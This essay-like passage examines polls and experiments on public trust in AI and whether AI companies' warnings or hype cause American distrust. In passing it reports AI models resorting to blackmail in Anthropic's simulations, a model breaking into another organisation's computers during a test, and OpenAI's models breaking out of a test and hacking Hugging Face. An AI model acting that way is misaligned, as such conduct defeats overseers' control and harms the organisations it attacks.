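| AI will be good for medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about everything except the companies. This gap seems to have persisted into 2026, when more than half of LEAP's experts were hopeful about AI's effect on the country, while 16% of the public told Pew that AI would be good for society.

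It may be partly right that the public is too gloomy because it knows less, but Pew's experts aren't neutral judges. Many work for companies that sell AI, and selection probably favours optimists among them too. Knowing how a model works also doesn't make someone an authority on employment.

Experts' trust in AI companies also seems to depend on where they work. About 60% of those at universities lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with roughly 40% of those at private companies. Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain this difference, because both groups know the field well. Having a stake in AI may lead people to judge the industry's safeguards more favorably, although people who already trusted companies may have been more willing to join them.

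### Other countries

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published a 37-country survey, and the two seem at first to contradict each other. Gallup found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 countries, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI said it would improve their daily lives.

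Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June, and more of them expected AI to eliminate jobs than to create them (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In most of the countries surveyed, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited.

Both polls can be right. Pew's list of countries included France and Germany, for which Gallup didn't yet have results. Gallup compared positive and negative feelings, whereas Pew asked whether concern outweighed excitement. A shopkeeper in Brazil who likes using a chatbot to write advertisements but worries about her son's job could give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a concerned one.

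According to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of Pew's report by the Russian news agency АПН, 76% of people in both Australia and South Korea expected AI to destroy jobs, as did 71% in the United States and 61% in Britain. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. In every country, more people said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than said it would narrow it.

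A country's income seems to matter. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that fear of job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. But wealthy countries also differ from each other. In a YouGov poll of nine Western countries, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative than people in the five Western European countries.

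Optimism about AI abroad doesn't necessarily mean that people there understand it better. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that an average of 57% of the people in Gallup's survey had never used AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, says that a median of 43% used it daily, but that is probably the share who had ever used it, since the two figures add up to 100%. Gallup conducted the study with Microsoft, which has an interest in good news about AI, though Gallup still reported bad news about the United States, Microsoft's home country.

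Public hope and worry about AI can also rise together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

### Disliking AI and understanding it

Americans don't have a rosy view of AI overall. Most expect it to lead to job losses, few trust AI companies to manage it, and very few are mainly excited about it. They are more hopeful about its use in medicine, but still much less so than experts.

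That doesn't make Americans well informed, because people can dislike AI for bad reasons. The evidence on whether familiarity reduces worry is mixed. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who never used it. But people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to be worried than people with no more than a high school education.

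Heavy users of AI are also more pessimistic than optimistic about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from February and March, 34% of them expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years and 23% expected it to be good. Among people who didn't use AI, the figures were 46% and 11%. We can't tell from these figures whether using AI makes people less worried or less worried people are more willing to use it, and Gallup's researchers told Gault that they couldn't tell from their own data either.

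The most serious gap in the polling is on safeguards, the subject on which companies have the most to gain from sounding reassuring. A pollster could ask whether an AI model has ever broken into another organisation's computers during a test (it has), or whether developers know how to control AI much more capable than people (they don't). Someone who loathes AI and distrusts Altman could easily get both questions wrong, and nobody seems to have measured how many Americans would.

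## Whether company messages cause those beliefs

Polls show that Americans are wary of AI and distrust the companies that build it, but they can't show whether anything the companies said caused this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 national survey that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions on AI. Reassuring messages from the companies might have increased these people's trust and weakened their support for restrictions, but people who already disliked regulation might also be quicker to trust the companies.

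For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Experience with tools such as ChatGPT was one of the things associated with how worried people were about AI, but this survey couldn't show which caused which either. Surveys also can't easily measure what people have heard from AI companies, since hardly anyone could list the interviews with AI executives they have seen over three years.

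An experiment avoids these problems by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. If the groups are large enough, they should differ only in the message they received, so the messages probably caused any later difference in their opinions.

### Articles about danger

In the largest recent test of wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 815 Americans seven or eight pages to read about AI. Four groups read neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Half of these articles described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them".

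Human-like language made no clear difference to what people thought about safety testing, the replacement of workers or AI's effect on society, although critics often blame it for AI hype.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read about severe risks. Their packet contained a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophe, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. On a five-point scale, the group's average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85. Their average confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85.

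The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, which could have caused a drop by itself. But the other four groups answered the same questions, and their confidence rose slightly. The people who read about severe risks ended up about half a point lower than those groups on both measures. Anthropic wrote one of the three articles, so a company's own warning may have helped lower confidence in safety testing.

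The neutral articles also accidentally tested ordinary company messages, because companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia had written two of the three articles in each neutral packet, including OpenAI's announcement of a new model. People who read these packets rated AI's effect on society 0.05 to 0.13 points higher afterwards. The researchers tested so many outcomes that changes this small could be chance, and they had no comparison group that read nothing.

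### Articles about benefits

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen also ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. One group read a made-up news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, education and public safety. Another read a similar article about how AI would make these things worse, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the differences from the control group.

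| Outcome | Hopeful article | Alarming article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects AI to have good effects | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Supports developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Supports federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |

The alarming article had at least twice the effect of the hopeful one. The researchers removed people from the two article groups if they spent less than 30 seconds on the page, but couldn't do the same for the control group, which had no article. The people left in the article groups may therefore have been more careful readers than those in the control group, which could distort comparisons between them.

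Much shorter messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 59% of people who read one sentence about AI and social progress supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read one about its dangers and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) also found that bad news had more effect than good news. About 2,000 American and British managers each watched one of three two-minute videos, which summarised research on how AI raises productivity, summarised research on how it displaces workers, or gave plain facts about AI companies.

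The video about job losses reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if it had no effect. The productivity video had no clear effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, so there may have been little room to make them more positive. The productivity video did lead managers whose teams seldom used AI to promote it more.

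Hopeful messages sometimes affect people's views on policy. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that good news about AI's environmental effects made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Palm's team found no such effect on regulation, perhaps because their article was about jobs and health care, and people may have had more settled views on those subjects than on AI's environmental effects.

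A September 2026 Morning Consult poll, described in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026), found a larger change. After 1,522 American adults reviewed 65 examples of AI doing useful things, the share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%. One example was a Mayo Clinic tool that spotted pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis. However, Scribner doesn't mention a control group, and respondents could have guessed from the examples that the pollster hoped for a favorable answer.

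### Whether the speaker matters

None of these experiments tested whether a company's name on a message makes it more or less persuasive. That matters for the incentive argument because people might believe a scientist who says AI is safe but ignore an executive who says the same thing.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in China that came closer to testing this. In it, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a made-up post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a visible or invisible risk of AI. The post appeared to come from one of six sources: an AI company, a scientist, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Participants rated how credible the information was, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post.

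Zhang published the data in June with a description of the method but no findings. The experiment had about 106 people for each source, so it would reliably detect a difference between companies and scientists only if that difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect of the job-loss video on managers. Every post described a risk, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a company reassures them.

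Some weak evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found warnings of catastrophe fairly convincing when the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and hacking Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed implausible to them.

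Participants also disbelieved many of the claims in a script about AI's wonderful effects on health, food and the economy. This fits the idea that people discount sales talk. But Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are too small and unusual to represent the public. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not account for all of the difference.

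### Minutes of reading and years of exposure

Nobody has tested how years of exposure to AI companies' messages affects people's beliefs. These experiments lasted from under a minute to about an hour, and mostly measured opinions straight afterwards. The effects could fade within a week, in which case a 0.4-point change would be weak evidence about public opinion. But small effects could build up if people hear the same message every day, a possibility Hou and colleagues mention for human-like language.

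A better experiment would randomly choose 5,000 people to receive a weekly summary of AI companies' announcements for a year, and another 5,000 to receive independent reporting. Researchers could then test both groups and compare what they know, including about failed safeguards. Even this would measure only the effect of adding messages to what people had already heard.

The experiments so far show that reading about AI can change opinions, and that alarming material usually changes them more than hopeful material does. The fifth premise requires that companies' actual messages have made the public understand AI less well, and the experiments don't show this. Most of them measured attitudes and intentions rather than understanding. A reader who becomes more hopeful after reading an article may understand AI better or worse, depending on whether the article was accurate.

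### Four explanations of American distrust

Some people in the industry think its leaders have frightened the public. In March 2026, David Sacks said on a podcast that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", Axios reported. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argued that the leaders had repeatedly told people AI might replace them or do something worse, and now seemed baffled that people believed them.

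*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compared Anthropic unfavourably with airlines, which avoid mentioning safety in advertisements because it makes passengers think of crashes. One of Anthropic's television advertisements, which Altman thought was satire, showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI.

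Airlines can keep quiet about safety because passengers know that millions of flights have landed safely and that investigators examine crashes. AI companies have no comparable record.

Amodei defended himself in a post on X on 15 August. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought the causes of this suspicion went back decades. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work, but that a cheerful marketing campaign wouldn't, because most people now consider it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer.

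In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei also argued that honesty about risks was at least as good for the industry's credibility as ignoring them. Amodei has an interest in concluding that his own warnings aren't to blame, just as investors have one in asking for better publicity. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* agreed with him that few benefits had appeared, and added that people had some reason to be suspicious, given how much the American military and police now rely on AI.

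Two other explanations don't depend on the warnings or a long history of distrust. People may have had bad experiences with AI, such as losing a job, living near a data centre or using chatbots that invent facts. Or they may ignore what executives say about AI because they notice that executives profit from praising it. The four explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Countries | Users and non-users |
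| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives' warnings | Worry rises and falls with the warnings | People worry most where American executives get most attention | People who follow the news worry more, whether or not they use AI |
| General distrust and undelivered promises | Distrust is older than ChatGPT and eases as benefits arrive | People worry most where they distrust institutions in general | Users who benefit are less distrustful |
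| Bad experiences | Worry follows layoffs and construction | People worry most where these are common | Users' views depend on how well AI works for them |
| Discounting self-interest | Hopeful claims never help much | Similar wherever companies sell AI | Non-users stay unimpressed, while users judge for themselves |

In Pew's polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. Executives signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, only six months after ChatGPT came out, so either could have caused the jump. It is hard to explain the jump by saying that people discount company messages, because people who ignore a sales pitch should keep the opinion they already had. Distrust that goes back decades can't explain a sudden change either, unless ChatGPT gave people a new reason to apply it to AI.

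Many leaders then became more hopeful in 2024 and 2025, and several gave stark warnings about jobs or loss of control in 2026. If their words drove public opinion, worry should have eased and then returned. Gallup's results fit this pattern quite well, since attitudes to AI and trust in businesses' use of it improved for two years before worsening in 2026. But the fights over data centres also grew in 2026, which may explain some of the worsening, and Pew's overall figure hardly moved over the same period.

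More frequent polling could help researchers compare opinion before and after a famous warning. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated survey that had produced 766 daily estimates of American support for AI by the end of May 2026, but it had only 8,551 respondents, or about 11 a day. If about half of them supported AI, a comparison of the month before a warning with the month after would have a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, which is too large to detect most plausible effects.

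In YouGov's poll, people in the English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than people in the Western European ones. This fits the first explanation, since American executives give their warnings in English, but English speakers also share news, films and many of the same technology companies. Fear of job losses is more common in rich countries, perhaps because more people there do office work. Gallup found that negative feelings also prevailed in Egypt and Palestine, where Amodei's interviews and American data centres seem unlikely to be the reason.

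Users are less worried about AI than non-users, which fits the idea that good experiences with AI improve people's views of it, but even heavy users in America lean pessimistic. University of Pennsylvania researchers expected views of AI to improve between 2024 and 2025 as people became more familiar with it, but they found no significant improvement, according to TUN's *AI Perceived More Negatively Than Climate or General Science, Study Finds*.

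Younger adults have become more worried since 2023, although many of them use AI. They are also the most likely to be looking for the entry-level jobs that Amodei said were at risk, so the warnings and the job market could both be responsible.

Comparing individual executives supports Amodei's view more than his critics'. Common Dreams reported that in CNBC's August poll of young Americans, more than two thirds did not trust Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google to expand AI responsibly. Neither is known for warning of catastrophe. General distrust is a simpler explanation for these results, although one executive's warnings could damage trust in all of them.

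Warnings probably still added to the public's worry, and those about jobs are more likely to have done so than those about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The result fits managers' strong reaction to the video about job losses, though a message can mobilise people without making them distrust a company.

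### Overconfidence in AI products

There is little evidence that companies' messages make people rely on products that aren't reliable enough, though such reliance could harm them. Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which human-like language, or words about trustworthiness, made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

In a Quinnipiac poll that Gioino cites, more than three quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. They may be less cautious in practice, because a fluent, confident answer can seem reliable even to someone who has read nothing from the chatbot's developer. To separate the effect of company messages from the effect of the answers themselves, researchers would need to show an advertisement to only some people and then count how many of a chatbot's errors each group accepts. None of the experiments here did this.

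### Complacency about risk

There is somewhat better evidence that optimistic messages can make people less interested in regulation. Brodeur and colleagues found this effect in an experiment, and it fits the 2023 survey, in which people who trusted AI companies were more likely to oppose restrictions. But Palm's team found no effect of a hopeful article on support for regulation, and most Americans don't trust AI companies.

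Complacency among a few influential people could matter more than average public opinion. If a reassuring briefing persuades 20 senators that a company's safety tests are adequate, a bill might fail even though most voters support it. Experiments on the public can't show how often this happens. They also haven't tested whether a company's description of its own safeguards convinces people that the safeguards work.

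### Warnings that people ignore

If people think companies use fear as marketing, they may ignore a warning that is true. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous. A careful company warns the public about 90% of its dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of its safe ones. After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the company also likes the publicity, and warns about 60% of its safe models. The chance that a model is dangerous after a warning is only:

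(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

A sensible listener would hardly react to the second company's warnings, even though it still reports 90% of the real dangers. A careful company would also suffer if the public believed it behaved like the second one.

Some politicians and investors, including Sacks, already dismiss warnings in this way. It is less clear that the public does. In a Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups weren't convinced by executives' warnings, but Engagious doesn't say they thought the warnings were marketing. They may have found the danger far-fetched, or disliked the people who described it.

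If the focus groups are representative, an incident that outsiders can confirm persuades people who doubt executives. But that evidence would come too late for a danger that is irreversible the first time it happens.

### Distrust of independent experts

People who feel misled by AI companies might also stop listening to scientists with no commercial interest in AI. In the experiment by Palm's team, the alarming article made people more inclined, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. The hopeful article had no clear effect. The experiment shows that bad news about AI can affect views of science more generally, but it doesn't show that exaggeration by companies has this effect, because the alarming article described AI's risks, not dishonest companies.

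So far, most of the distrust seems limited to the companies. In Anthropic's large survey, Americans trusted independent experts far more than AI companies to make decisions about AI. In the University of Pennsylvania study, people likewise viewed AI science more negatively than science in general.

That distinction may be hard to maintain when companies employ many of the leading experts and pay for much of the research. A professor who advises an AI company could be giving an honest opinion about its safety, but the public can't easily tell. Zhang's participants reported their trust in science before and after reading a post about AI's risks, so the data could show whether the post damages that trust more when it comes from an AI company than from a scientist.
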